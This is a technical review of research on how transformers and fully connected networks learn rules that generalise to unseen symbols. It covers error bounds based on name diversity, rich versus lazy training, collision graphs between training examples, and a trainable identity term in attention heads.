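The main result, Theorem 3.4, puts a limit on the error for any string $x$ that matches one of the training templates $z$, including strings made entirely of unseen names:

$$|\hat f(x) - f_*(z)| \le C\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}} + C\sqrt{\frac{1}{\rho}}$$

The left side is the distance between the network's answer and the correct label. The bound holds with probability at least $1 - \delta - e^{-cn}$ over the random choice of training examples. The constants $c$ and $C$ depend on the templates, their labels and the network's settings, but not on $n$ or ρ.

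The first term shrinks as the number of examples $n$ grows. The theorem allows the training labels to contain random errors, and averaging more labels brings the result closer to the true label. δ is the accepted risk of an unlucky training set. Reducing δ from 5 percent to 1 percent increases this term by only about a quarter, while halving the term takes four times as many examples. The small extra probability $e^{-cn}$ covers training sets in which some template is badly underrepresented.

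The second term depends on the variety of names, which ρ measures:

$$\rho = \min_{z}\,\min_{t}\,\frac{1}{P(t \text{ fills a wildcard of } z)}$$

The most overused token $t$ in any template $z$ sets the minimum. If half of one template's examples use the name `a`, ρ is at most 2, however many other names there are. If the names come evenly from an alphabet of $m$ tokens and no template has more than $w$ wildcards, ρ is $m/w$, as Guan and Bradic note. For the two programs, ρ is $m/2$.

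The toy case shows why shared names cause errors. Suppose the similarity of two strings also rises by 1 for each position where their letters match. If the training set contains every pair of letters from an alphabet of $m$ letters, and the penalty is close to zero, the method fits the training labels perfectly. But it gives CC a score of $1 + 2/(m+2)$ and CD a score of $-1 + 2/(m+2)$. With two training letters the scores are 1.5 and -0.5, and with 98 letters they are 1.02 and -0.98. The method puts some of the weight on particular letters instead of the rule, and this share shrinks as the alphabet grows.

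In the bound, more examples cannot make up for too few names, because the second term does not contain $n$. The theorem also gives no values for $c$ and $C$, so it cannot predict how many examples a particular task needs. Boix-Adserà and colleagues list tight limits on the amount of data and the width as an open problem.

The exact rate is less certain than the formula suggests, because the appendix chooses the penalty λ in proportion to $n$. In the toy case with equal numbers of examples from both templates and no shared names, λ = $n/20$ gives scores of about 0.84 and -0.76 however large $n$ becomes, so the signs are right but the scores never reach +1 and -1. If λ grows more slowly than $n$, the proof's estimates still imply that the error goes to zero as $n$ and ρ grow, though more slowly in ρ than the stated bound.

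The theorem depends on several conditions:

- The transformer has one layer, made up of attention and a fully connected part. It lacks the shortcuts around each part and the rescaling steps that standard transformers have.
- The number of heads and the sizes of all the internal vectors are infinite.
- Training changes only the last layer and uses squared error, weight decay and infinitely small steps.
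- The nonlinear function in the fully connected part is a cosine, which makes an otherwise difficult integral solvable. The researchers conjecture that most functions other than polynomials would also work.
- There are finitely many templates. They are disjoint and all end with the same marker.
- The two attention settings and the frequency and shift of the cosine can have almost any values. The exceptions are so rare that a random choice has zero probability of hitting one.

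The result assumes squared error partly for convenience, because that loss gives an exact formula for the prediction. Classifiers are usually trained with logistic loss, which has no such formula. Guan and Bradic extend the argument to logistic loss with a different proof. They first show that a small enough penalty separates the templates by any desired margin, provided that every template is well represented in the training set and names never overlap. They then bound how much accidental overlaps between names can reduce that margin. Their theory also keeps every layer but the last fixed.

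### Training only the last layer

Boix-Adserà and colleagues also tested the central prediction on finite transformers. They trained only the last layer to tell αβα from αββ and left all other weights at their random starting values. The network learned to classify strings with unseen symbols. Since the attention weights were untrained, the comparisons between symbols came entirely from random heads.

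This way of training took a lot of compute. The researchers used 64 heads per layer and 10,000 passes through the training data, compared with their usual 16 and 1,000. It also took more training examples than training all the weights.

The researchers tried starting the attention weights at the usual size, 8 times that size and 64 times that size. Larger weights helped, and they suggest this is because larger weights push softmax towards all-or-nothing choices, which makes relations between symbols count for more. This agrees with the expansion in the proof, where the information about matches is faint when β is small. A faint signal makes $N$ nearly singular, and the toy case with the factor 0.01 shows how sensitive the scores then become. To strengthen the signal more directly, they propose adding a trainable multiple of the identity matrix to $W_K W_Q^T$.

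The experiment supports the mechanism in the proof, although it did not meet all of the proof's conditions. The networks had finite width, and the standard design in this set of experiments has two layers. The result therefore suggests that random attention can be enough outside the theorem's exact setting, at least for a simple task.

### When every layer is trained

Training adjusts all the weights in an ordinary transformer, and the theorem does not establish whether this helps or hurts. In the experiments it clearly helped, since fully trained networks needed fewer examples and fewer passes. Boix-Adserà and colleagues leave the reason as an open question. One plausible reason is that training strengthens the comparisons that random heads make only weakly. The kernel in the proof would then change during training, so the formula with a fixed $N$ would no longer apply.

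This effect can be large in simpler networks. Tong and Pehlevan trained fully connected networks on the same-or-different task and varied how much their internal features changed during training. Networks whose features changed substantially needed far fewer training symbols, and the number hardly depended on the length of the vectors representing the symbols. When the features stayed nearly fixed, the number needed grew with that length, at worst with its square. An analysis that assumes fixed features can therefore greatly overestimate how much variety a fully trained network needs. The networks Tong and Pehlevan studied have no attention, so the numbers do not apply to transformers.

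Training every layer can also remove a condition the proof relies on, that familiar and unseen names have equally random embeddings. Under that condition, the later layers cannot treat the two differently. Once training adjusts the embeddings of familiar names, the rest of the network may come to depend on features that only those names have. This fits Lazić and colleagues' finding that keeping the token vectors fixed helps with new names, although their task also involves writing names out.

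The results for fully trained networks also depend on choices that the theorem does not address. On the αβα and αββ task, a learning rate that was too high or too low could harm performance on new names even when training error was close to zero. Depth had no clear effect with 512 training examples, but deeper networks usually did better with 1,024. Smaller embeddings generally worked better than larger ones with 1,024 examples, although the theorem assumes infinitely large ones to make the mathematics tractable.

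Some proofs cover trained attention, but for tests other than reasoning with unseen symbols. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) analyses a one-layer transformer that starts with all its weights at zero and learns to reason step by step about binary trees. Gradient descent brings the training loss to zero, and the trained network also handles trees it has not seen. However, the nodes of these trees come from one fixed set, so the result covers new arrangements of familiar symbols.

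*How Transformers Learn In-Context Recall Tasks?* (2025) reports a less encouraging result. It examines whether one-layer transformers can recall a word from their input when that word was never a correct answer in training. Suitable weights for this exist, but gradient descent does not naturally find them. Models did as well on unseen answers as on familiar ones only when the researchers had rewritten all the relevant weight matrices in a special form. Training even one of these matrices from scratch removed the ability, and in the ordinary models the error on unseen answers grew without limit. The answers here are words, as in a symbol-label task, so this result does not contradict Theorem 3.4. But it does mean that proving a transformer can represent a rule for new names is not enough to show that ordinary training will find it.

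## Whether networks without attention can pass

A fully connected network has no attention, so nothing in its design compares one token with another. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that such networks fail on unseen symbols however many examples they train on. Tong and Pehlevan trained fully connected networks that could distinguish "same" from "different" on unseen symbols, in some cases after training on only five symbols. Both results hold because the two groups present symbols to their networks differently.

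### The proof of failure

In the proof, the network has a separate input for each symbol at each position. An input is 1 if its symbol stands at its position, and 0 otherwise. Two-letter strings from the alphabet A, B, C and D need eight inputs:

| String | A first | B first | C first | D first | A second | B second | C second | D second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
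| CC | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| CD | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the training strings contain only A and B, the four inputs for C and D are 0 in every training example. As in Marcus's argument, training therefore leaves the weights leading out of those inputs at their random starting values.

A unit in the first layer adds up the weights of the inputs that are 1. For CC it adds the weights of "C first" and "C second", and for CD those of "C first" and "D second". The network could detect the repetition in CC only if "C first" and "C second" were linked in some way, but their weights are random numbers, as unrelated as those of "C first" and "D second".

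Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove this by swapping inputs. They exchange all of a trained network's weights for "C second" with those for "D second". Training was equally likely to produce this new network, because both sets of weights started with the same distribution and no training example used either set. The new network gives CC the output that the old one gave CD, and vice versa. Over all random starting weights, the outputs on CC and CD therefore have the same distribution. A particular network may score CC above CD, but the opposite is equally likely.

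This sets a minimum for the error. If the average output is $a$ on both strings, the expected squared error is at least $(a-1)^2$ on CC and $(a+1)^2$ on CD. The larger of these is never below 1, which is the error of a network that always answers 0. Training on more letters does not help, because the weights for the remaining unseen letters are still random.

The proof rests on these assumptions:

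- Each symbol has its own input at each position, and the starting weights are independent random draws from a normal distribution.
- Training uses gradient descent, on single examples or in batches, or Adam, a common variant of it.
- There are at least as many unseen symbols as positions in the string.
- The templates consist only of wildcards and do not all have the same label.

The network can have any depth, and training can run for any number of steps at any learning rate. The condition on wildcards excludes tasks such as telling αS from αT, which a network can solve by looking at the regular token. The swap still works for the two programs because they differ only in the eleventh token, so one can exchange the inputs that represent two unseen names at that position.

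A large enough fully connected network can approximate any continuous function, so weights that solve the task exist, but training does not find them. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) gives a similar explanation for failure on Marcus's copying task. People find it natural to apply the same operation to every digit, but a standard fully connected network is not biased towards treating positions alike, so copying is only one of many possible one-to-one mappings it could learn.

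### Giving each symbol one vector

In *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, Tong and Pehlevan (2024) object that the proof depends on an unusual way of presenting symbols. Networks normally represent each symbol with an embedding that is the same at every position. Boix-Adserà and colleagues' transformers do this, but the fully connected networks in their proof do not. Their two theorems therefore compare networks that differ in their inputs as well as in attention.

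With shared embeddings, the network receives CC as C's vector twice, and CD as C's vector followed by D's. Exchanging the vectors for C and D now affects both positions, not just the second, and turns CC into DD. Because CC and DD have the same label, the symmetry still exists but no longer forces a wrong answer.

Earlier work had already considered the importance of encoding. In *Generalizing Outside the Training Set*, Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper (2020) proved a similar failure for rules about whether two parts of an input are identical, and their result for neural networks also depends on how the inputs are encoded. *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?* (2016) compared giving each letter from A to Z its own input with giving each letter a random 26-bit code.

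The vectors must be the same at every position, and they must overlap with the vectors of training symbols. If each position had its own table of random vectors, C's vector in the first position would be unrelated to its vector in the second, and the swap would work again. The separate inputs for C have nothing in common with those for A and B, so nothing the network learns about A and B affects how it handles C. Random vectors of finite length usually overlap a little by chance, so the trained weights have some effect on an unseen symbol. C's overlaps with the training symbols are also the same in both positions, because the positions share the same vectors.

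Tong and Pehlevan checked whether training would succeed in practice, since getting around the proof does not show that it will. They trained a network with an embedding layer and four hidden layers of 256 units on half of a set of symbols and tested it on the other half. The network did clearly better than chance when the whole set had more than about 512 symbols, and was nearly perfect above about 4,096.

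They also prove that any network answers new inputs correctly if it fits its training data, if neither its output nor the right answer changes too abruptly, and if every new input lies close enough to a training input. But in the worst case, the amount of data this takes grows exponentially with the length of the input. The result also cannot explain how a network could succeed after seeing only a few symbols, because long random vectors are usually far apart.

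### Rich and lazy training

Tong and Pehlevan (2025) explain the result by how much the network's internal features change during training. In "rich" training, the features change substantially and adapt to the task. In "lazy" training, they stay close to their random starting values, and the network fits the labels through tiny changes to many weights.

One number, γ, controls whether training is rich or lazy. The researchers divide the network's output by γ and multiply the learning rate by γ². When γ is very small, the division magnifies the output so much that tiny weight changes are enough to fit the labels. They use γ = 1 for rich training and γ = 0.00001 for lazy training.

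Each symbol is a vector of $d$ random numbers. The network has one hidden layer and receives two such vectors joined end to end. This is equivalent to giving each symbol its own input and then applying a fixed embedding matrix.

They first show by hand that four hidden units can do the task. Let $p$ be the sum of the numbers in the first vector and $q$ the sum in the second. The network computes

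$$f = |p+q| - \rho\,|p-q|$$

and answers "same" if the result is positive. The number ρ here is a weight, not the data diversity of the transformer theorem. Suppose C's numbers add up to 3, D's add up to -1, and ρ is 2. Then CC gives 6, DD gives 2, and CD gives 2 - 8 = -6.

A "same" pair always gives a positive result because $p - q$ is zero. A "different" pair can wrongly give a positive result if the two sums are close. For example, sums of 3 and 2 give 5 - 2 = 3 with ρ = 2, but 5 - 10 = -5 with ρ = 10. For random vectors, the network gets a "different" pair right with probability $(2/\pi)\arctan\rho$, which is about 94 percent for ρ = 10 and 99 percent for ρ = 100.

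Richly trained networks learn a similar arrangement. Hidden units that push the answer towards "same" have nearly parallel weights for the two vectors, like the sum $p+q$. Units that push towards "different" have nearly opposite weights, like the difference $p-q$, and their output weights were about 1.56 times as large on average. This ratio is far below 10, but a trained network has many hidden units that combine the numbers in different ways, so their errors tend to average out.

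From this structure, Tong and Pehlevan estimate the accuracy on unseen symbols after rich training on $L$ symbols, for $L$ of at least 3:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx \frac12 + \frac12\,\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{2(L^2-L)}{13(\pi-2)}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives about 91 percent for three symbols and 97 percent for five. For two symbols, a separate estimate gives 75 percent. The length of the vectors does not appear in the formula. The derivation is heuristic, but simulations agree with it closely.

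Lazy networks cannot form these paired weights, but they can use a statistical difference between the two kinds of pair. For example, the sum of all $2d$ numbers has twice the variance for "same" pairs, because each number occurs twice. This signal is weak. Tong and Pehlevan prove that the error shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-L/d^2}$, up to constants, so doubling the length of the vectors requires at most about four times as many symbols. In their simulations, lazy networks often needed hundreds or thousands of symbols.

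These accuracies may be slightly too high, because the researchers report each network's best test accuracy at any point in training. That is unlikely to explain a gap between five symbols and hundreds.

### Tests with pictures

Tong and Pehlevan repeated the comparison with three kinds of images, turning each image into a plain list of numbers before feeding it to the same type of network.

In the first task, an image contains two small blocks of random black and white pixels, and the network has to classify the blocks as identical or different. Rich networks needed fewer training patterns than lazy ones to classify new patterns correctly. Their accuracy also stayed perfect as the images got larger, while the accuracy of lazy networks fell.

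The second task uses pentominoes, shapes made of five squares, and counts rotations of a shape as the same shape. There are only 18 shapes, and the researchers kept some for testing. Rich networks again did better, although their accuracy fell somewhat on larger images. Earlier researchers had found that a fully connected network did no better than chance on this task unless they trained it in stages, which Tong and Pehlevan's rich networks did not need.

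In the third task, the network must judge whether two photographs show the same class of object, using classes that were absent from its same-or-different training. It received features from an image-recognition network already trained on other photographs. Richer training generally helped, but the richest setting did worst, possibly because the network overfitted to its limited set of images.

These tests show that the effect of rich training extends beyond random vectors. However, they are weaker tests of unseen symbols, because a new block pattern is a new combination of familiar pixels and so does not depend on inputs that were always 0 in training.

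### Encoding and training regime together

The theorem and the experiments do not conflict. The way the network receives symbols determines whether it can generalise at all, and the training regime determines how many symbols it needs:

| How the network receives symbols | Rich training | Lazy training |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input for each symbol and position | fails with any amount of data | fails with any amount of data |
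| One random vector per symbol, shared by all positions | nearly perfect with about 5 training symbols | often needs hundreds or thousands |

The top row is the same for both regimes because Boix-Adserà and colleagues' proof holds however much the features change. The bottom row is for networks with one hidden layer on the same-or-different task. The deeper network in the 2024 paper needed about 2,000 training symbols to become nearly perfect. Less rich training could explain part of that difference, but the networks also differed in other ways.

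The two kinds of encoding become more alike as vectors get longer, because longer random vectors are more nearly perpendicular. In the limit, they overlap no more than separate inputs do. A lazy fully connected network then treats all strings with no symbols in common as equally similar, and fails even though its vectors are shared. The transformer theorem also assumes infinitely long vectors and fixed features, yet the transformer still generalises, so attention makes a provable difference in this setting. The same-or-different results show that networks with finite vectors and rich training do not need attention, at least for two symbols.

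Tong and Pehlevan (2024) found relational tasks on which fully connected networks beat transformers. In one, the network must pick which of five evenly spaced points on a circle is closest to a sixth point. The fully connected network reached a lower error with less computation, and still did well on circles of other sizes, where the transformer quickly got worse. In another, the network must find the odd one out among six points. When the researchers moved the odd point further away than in training, only the fully connected network stayed perfect.

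These results provide little evidence about unseen names. The inputs are points in a plane, so a new point can lie very close to one from training, whereas an unseen name may resemble no training name. The networks also trained on an endless supply of fresh examples. The researchers expect this to favour fully connected networks, and suggest that transformers might do better when data is limited.

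### Giving the network the match table

Boix-Adserà and colleagues also ran a control in which a fully connected network receives the match table as extra input. They compared it with a fully connected network without the table and with a transformer. For CC and CD, the table is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The top right entry is 1 for AA and BB and 0 for AB and BA, so it varies during training and the network can learn from it. It is also 1 for CC and 0 for CD. A network that doubles this entry and subtracts 1 gives the right answer for any two names.

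The table also removes the obstacle in the kernel argument. Suppose the similarity of two strings is the number of entries where both their tables have a 1. This number is twice the similarity in the toy case for attention, so the template matrix is again invertible.

The difficulty for a fully connected network with separate inputs is therefore finding which positions match. Once it has the matches, predicting the label from them is an ordinary learning problem. Even with the table, though, the network need not use the matches. It still receives the separate inputs, so it can also memorise particular strings, and the untrained weights for new names add noise to its output.

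Tong and Pehlevan tested a stricter version, in which the network receives only the dot products between points. In the circle task, it gets the dot product of the sixth point with each of the other five, and the point with the largest dot product is the answer. This network learned the task with the least computation. But after training on points in clockwise order, it did no better than the others at generalising to points in scrambled order.

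It also failed at a version of the odd-one-out task in which five points lie on a line and the sixth lies off it. No single dot product identifies the odd point, so the network has to combine several. It could do this only after the researchers added two more layers.

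## How many different names training must contain

Attention allows a transformer to compare names, but it can still memorise its training examples. To find out how much data a transformer needs to learn the rule, Boix-Adserà and colleagues trained networks on sets of increasing size. The names in each set of n examples come from an alphabet of n, and the test names come from a separate alphabet of 100.

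The test loss is the average squared difference between the network's answer and the label. With labels of +1 and -1, a network that always answers 0 has a loss of 1. A network that answers +1 or -1 at random has a loss of about 2, because half of its answers are off by 2. So a network that has memorised its training set can have a higher loss on new names than one that always answers 0.

Performance on the two programs improved gradually between about ten and ten thousand examples, and the network did not switch from memorising to following the rule at any single point. For the αβα and αββ task, the main improvement probably happens at several hundred to a thousand examples, because training and design choices should matter most when a network is close to learning the rule. The number of examples per weight update mattered most at n = 512, and extra layers helped more clearly at n = 1,024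 than at 512.

These experiments do not isolate the effect of more names, because the number of examples grows with the number of names. Each example contains two names, so a name occurs in two examples on average, whatever the size of the alphabet. Larger training sets can also mean more weight updates. Training made 1,000 passes through the data, with up to 1,024 examples per update, so a network with 1,024 examples or fewer got 1,000 updates, while one with 8,192 examples got 8,000. To measure the effect of names alone, researchers would have to vary the size of the alphabet while keeping the number of examples and updates fixed.

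### Harder tasks and different settings

Longer templates need more data. Boix-Adserà and colleagues trained networks to distinguish two random templates built from two wildcards, and performance got worse as the templates grew to about 20 symbols. One possible reason is that the network has more pairs of positions to compare, since the match table grows from 25 entries for five symbols to 400 for 20.

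More wildcards also made the task harder in most cases. In this test, the templates had five positions, which the researchers filled from a pool of two to seven wildcards. A template with more wildcards uses more names per example, so with the same alphabet each name appears more often. With 1,000 names, a given name occurs in 0.2 percent of examples if the template has two wildcards and in 0.5 percent if it has five.

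Several settings of the network also changed the result on the αβα and αββ task:

| Setting | Values compared | Result on new names |
|---|---|---|
| Examples per update | 32, 128 and 512 | fewer is better |
| Heads per layer | 1, 4, 16 and 64 | several are better than one |
| Length of embeddings | 32, 128 and 512 | shorter is generally better |

The advantage of small batches may come partly from extra training. With 512 examples, a batch size of 32 gives 16 updates per pass, and a batch size of 512 gives only one.

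The researchers also found that the transformer did better than a three-layer fully connected network and two kinds of recurrent network, which read a string one symbol at a time.

### How the researchers chose which network to report

The researchers took all of these results from the point in training that performed best on their validation set of unseen names. This choice uses information about new names that someone training only on familiar names would not have, though it does not leak the test answers.

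They also tried four learning rates for the two programs, from 0.00001 to 0.01, and for each curve kept the one with the "best generalization". It is unclear from the description whether they judged this on the validation set or the test set. If they used the test set, the reported losses are somewhat too low. Many of the other comparisons use a fixed learning rate of 0.001, which avoids this problem but may suit some networks better than others.

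The curves therefore show how well a transformer can perform with a given amount of data. Ordinary training may produce worse results, as it did in Anand and colleagues' tests with random vectors. A low training loss does not indicate when to stop training.

### A parameter that compares names directly

To strengthen the faint signal from matching names, Boix-Adserà and colleagues add one trainable number, a, to each head, which changes $W_K W_Q^T$ to $W_K W_Q^T + aI$. The head's scores become

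$$X(W_K W_Q^T + aI)X^T = X W_K W_Q^T X^T + a\,XX^T$$

Here the rows of $X$ are the tokens' vectors, so $XX^T$ is roughly the match table if we ignore position.

Suppose every vector has length 1, different vectors are perpendicular, a is 3, and the rest of the head contributes nothing. From the last position of ABA, the scores for the three positions are 3, 0 and 3, which softmax turns into weights of 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49. For ABB, the weights are 0.02, 0.49 and 0.49. CDC gives the same weights as ABA, and CDD the same as ABB, as would any other two names in those patterns.

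A standard head can learn to do this too, but it has to build the comparison from the names in its training data. Roughly, an example that rewards matching A with A strengthens the head's response along the direction of A's vector. If the vectors have 128 numbers and training contains 32 names, these names cover at most 32 of the 128 independent directions, so on average only a quarter of the squared length of a new random vector lies in the directions they cover. The names cover the space more evenly when there are more of them or when the vectors have fewer numbers, which may help explain why shorter embeddings worked better. This argument leaves out changes to the embeddings and to other layers. By contrast, every training example adjusts the same a, which applies equally to all names.

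In the proof, increasing $a$ moves the template matrix $N$ further from being non-invertible. In the toy case, raising the factor on the match term from 0.01 to 0.1 shrinks the required weights from 200 and -201 to 20 and -21, so an error in a similarity has a tenth of the effect.

In the experiments, the extra parameter, a, reduced the data needed roughly tenfold on several template tasks. The researchers also tested networks on whether the first symbol of a string is in the majority, a task with 128 templates for strings of eight symbols. There the data needed fell at least tenfold, but those networks had a second extra parameter per head, b, which helps with copying, so the reduction may not come from a alone.

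### Pretrained models and ordinary text

Large language models start new tasks from pretrained weights. Boix-Adserà and colleagues tested what difference this makes by training two versions of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, on the αβα and αββ task. One version started from OpenAI's trained weights and the other from random weights. The pretrained version did better on new names.

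One possible explanation is that GPT-2 had already learned something like the extra parameters. In some of its heads, the numbers on the diagonal of $W_K W_Q^T$ are much larger than the rest, a pattern the researchers say Trockman and Kolter noticed first. A matrix with a strong, even diagonal resembles a multiple of the identity matrix, so these heads would tend to match identical tokens. This evidence is only a resemblance, and a more direct test would be to remove the diagonals and measure how much performance drops. The names were also probably new only to the task, since GPT-2's original training text contained nearly all the tokens in its vocabulary.

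The researchers also trained GPT-2 from scratch on Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with and without the extra parameters. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. A perplexity of 64 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 64 tokens.

| Training text | Standard GPT-2 | With extra parameters | Reduction |
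|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext2 | 64.00 | 60.46 | 5.5% |
| Wikitext103 | 16.83 | 16.40 | 2.6% |

The change adds one a and one b to each of GPT-2's 144 heads, a total of 288 parameters in a model with 117 million. Because a and b are added together, the comparison doesn't show how much a contributes. The researchers give a single figure for each setting, without repeated runs to show how much it varies by chance. Predicting Wikipedia text also requires much more than matching names, so the gain is evidence that the change is useful for language models in general, not that it helps them reason about unseen names.

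### Measuring the variety of names

Data diversity (ρ), the measure of variety in the transformer theorem, depends on how often the most common name occurs. If a training set for the two programs uses 100 names equally often, ρ is 50. If one name, such as `x`, occurs in 20 percent of the examples of either program, ρ falls to 5, even if the other 99 names are still used equally often.

The theorem's error bound includes the square root of 1/ρ, which is about 0.14 for the even training set and 0.45 for the one that overuses `x`. Halving this quantity requires four times the diversity.

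The reason for caring about ρ is that training examples can share a name by accident. Guan and Bradic call this a collision, and calculate how often it happens. Suppose two examples each use two different names from an alphabet of m. The second example avoids both of the first one's names with probability $\frac{m-2}{m}\cdot\frac{m-3}{m-1}$, so the chance of a collision is

$$1 - \frac{(m-2)(m-3)}{m(m-1)} = \frac{4m-6}{m(m-1)}$$

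| Names in the alphabet (m) | ρ | Chance that two examples share a name |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 38% |
| 100 | 50 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.4% |

For large alphabets, the chance is close to 2/ρ. In Boix-Adserà and colleagues' experiments, where m equals n, each example collides with about four others at any large training size, so those four become a smaller share of the data as the training set grows.

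A single value of ρ also doesn't show how the chance of sharing a name varies between templates. In the same-or-different task with 100 names, ρ is 50, but two "same" examples share a name 1 percent of the time, a "same" and a "different" example 2 percent, and two "different" examples about 4 percent.

### Which examples collide

Without collisions, the similarity of two training examples depends only on their templates. A shared name can raise or lower it, which disturbs the rule the network learns. Guan and Bradic record these disturbances in a collision graph. Each training example is a dot, coloured by its template. A line joins two dots if the examples share a name, or if a name in one is a regular token in the other's template. Each line's weight is the difference between the two examples' actual similarity and the value in the template matrix.

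The arrangement of the lines matters as well as their number. Suppose each template has four wildcards, and the training set has four shared names, each occurring in exactly two examples. The four collisions could involve four separate pairs of examples, or one example could share a different name with each of four others. Each name is equally common in both cases, but the second arrangement concentrates the disturbance on one example. If every line has a weight of 1, the table of disturbances stretches a list of weights by a factor of at most 1 in the first case and 2 in the second. Guan and Bradic's simplest bound on the error grows in proportion to this factor.

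Collisions can also cancel out. Guan and Bradic give an example with the templates αβα and αββ, in which each template has four training examples. For the illustration, they count +1 if two examples have the same name for α, and -1 if they have the same name for β:

| | ABB | ACC | DBB | DCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ABA** | 0 | +1 | -1 | 0 |
| **ACA** | +1 | 0 | 0 | -1 |
| **DBD** | -1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
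| **DCD** | 0 | -1 | +1 | 0 |

Twelve of the 16 pairs share at least one name, yet every row and column sums to zero. The ideal rule gives all examples of the same template equal weight, so these disturbances cancel out in the scores. If every shared name raised the similarity instead, the disturbances would accumulate.

### From collisions to a guarantee

Guan and Bradic use the graph to work out when their classifier, which has fixed features and logistic loss, will be right about unseen names. The sign of the classifier's score is its answer. The margin is the score multiplied by the correct label, so it is positive when the answer is correct.

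An ideal classifier, trained without any collisions, can have as large a margin as one likes if the penalty λ is small enough. In its simplest form, the limit on how far collisions can move the real classifier's score $\hat f(x)$ from the ideal score $S(x)$ is

$$|\hat f(x) - S(x)| \le \frac{\kappa^2}{4\lambda^2 n}\,\|\Delta\| + \frac{1}{\lambda\sqrt n}\,\|\zeta\|$$

Here κ² is an upper limit on the similarities. The table Δ lists the disturbances between training examples, and $\|\Delta\|$ is the stretching factor from the four-wildcard case. Δ also has diagonal entries, because comparing an example with itself differs from comparing two examples with separate names. The list ζ contains the disturbances between the test string and the training examples, and $\|\zeta\|$ is its length as a vector. For a test string with unseen names, ζ is zero unless a training example uses one of the test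 template's regular tokens as a name.

If the ideal margin is 2 and the limit is 0.5, the real margin is at least 1.5 and the answer is correct. If the limit is 3, the answer may still be correct, but this is not guaranteed.

A smaller λ increases the ideal margin, but only slowly, roughly with the logarithm of 1/λ. It also makes the classifier more sensitive to collisions, and halving λ makes the first term of the limit four times as large. The guarantee is therefore useful only if collisions are rare or well arranged.

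The main theorem uses the smallest of five more detailed limits, some of which take cancellation into account. It holds with probability at least

$$1 - r e^{-n p_{\min}/8} - \delta$$

where r is the number of templates, $p_{\min}$ is the frequency of the rarest one, and δ is the accepted risk of an unusually bad set of collisions. The exponential term covers training sets with too few examples of some template. For two equally common templates and 100 examples, it is about 0.4 percent. A second theorem bounds the limit before anyone draws the training data. It uses the chance that two examples collide and the chance that one example collides with two others. The results also extend to tasks with more than two classes, where the margin is the gap between the right class's score and the next highest.

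To compare the limit with ρ, Guan and Bradic built eight small training sets for the same three templates, with different patterns of collisions. Four of them show the range:

| Pattern | Training examples | Colliding pairs | Estimate from ρ | Limit from the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few collisions in a small set | 12 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.0056 |
| Ten examples share one name | 30 | 50 | 1.00 | 0.0047 |
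| Collisions between two templates only | 36 | 3 | 0.17 | 0.0011 |
| Many collisions that partly cancel | 36 | 12 | 0.17 | 0.0022 |

The last two sets have the same size and the same ρ, but one limit is twice the other. The first set has only three colliding pairs but the largest limit of the four, partly because it is so small. The two right-hand columns come from different formulas, so the large gap between them does not mean one is a hundred times more accurate. These numbers are limits on error, calculated with collision weights the researchers chose, and the comparison does not include any trained model's accuracy.

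The same framework applies to methods that first rewrite a problem in abstract form, for example by replacing names and numbers with placeholders. Guan and Bradic show that, in this model, a weak version of this step improves the guaranteed margin only if it increases the separation between templates more than it increases the effects of collisions. They did not test this prediction experimentally.

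### Simulations with the extra parameters

Guan and Bradic also trained transformers on template tasks. Standard networks could learn to classify strings with unseen names, but they needed many examples. Modifying each head greatly improved accuracy, even with small training sets. In tests with embeddings from 64 to 4,096 numbers long, standard networks trained on up to 2,048 examples failed across a wide range of sizes, while the modified networks' error fell towards zero as the training set grew.

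The extra parameters start at zero in these networks, and the researchers multiply each one by 100. Each update can therefore change the match term 100 times as fast as it otherwise would. Part of the rapid improvement may come from this scaling rather than from the extra parameters alone.

The simulations support the value of comparing names directly, but they do not test the collision graph. As in the earlier experiments, the alphabet has as many names as there are training examples, and the researchers did not vary the pattern of collisions separately. They also trained without weight decay, although the theory requires a penalty on large weights. The paper's main text describes one-layer transformers with only the last layer trained, but its appendix lists two layers.

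For classification, most of the benefit came from parameter a. Parameter b was more important when the network had to output the majority symbol itself, especially with little training data.

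## Tasks where the answer is itself a new name

The simplest task with a name as its answer is copying. Its only template is α, with the label α. The training examples might be A with the answer A, B with B and C with C, and the network is then given D and has to output D. A network that reasons in written steps needs this ability constantly to carry names from one step to the next. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that large transformers make no progress on copying unseen tokens at the start of training.

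### Why copying does not extend to a new token

The proof uses a network with attention heads but no fully connected layer, and each token has one vector that serves as both its embedding and its unembedding. Since the input is a single token, attention has only one position to choose from and gives it a weight of 1. The query and key matrices then have no effect. What remains is a matrix M, the sum of the heads' products $W_V W_O^T$. If $w_x$ is the vector of the input token and we ignore position, the score of token j as the output is

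$$w_x^T M\, w_j$$

Training on A has to raise A's score when the input is A. The quickest way is to add a multiple of $w_A w_A^T$ to M, and this matrix responds only to the part of an input that lies along A's vector. Leaving aside M's small random starting values and a slight downward push on wrong answers, the first steps therefore turn M into

$$s\,(w_A w_A^T + w_B w_B^T + w_C w_C^T)$$

where s grows with training. If all the vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular, the input A gives A a score of s and every other token 0. The input D gives every token a score of 0, including D.

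Random vectors are only nearly perpendicular, so a little of the training carries over to D. The squared overlap between two random vectors of d numbers averages 1/d, which gives D a score of about 3s/d on its own input. That is 2 percent of s when d is 128, and 0.3 percent when d is 1,024. At d = 128, D's overlap with A is typically about 0.09 in size, and A's score on the input D is about s times that overlap. Unless D overlaps negatively with all three training tokens, one of them will usually score higher than D.

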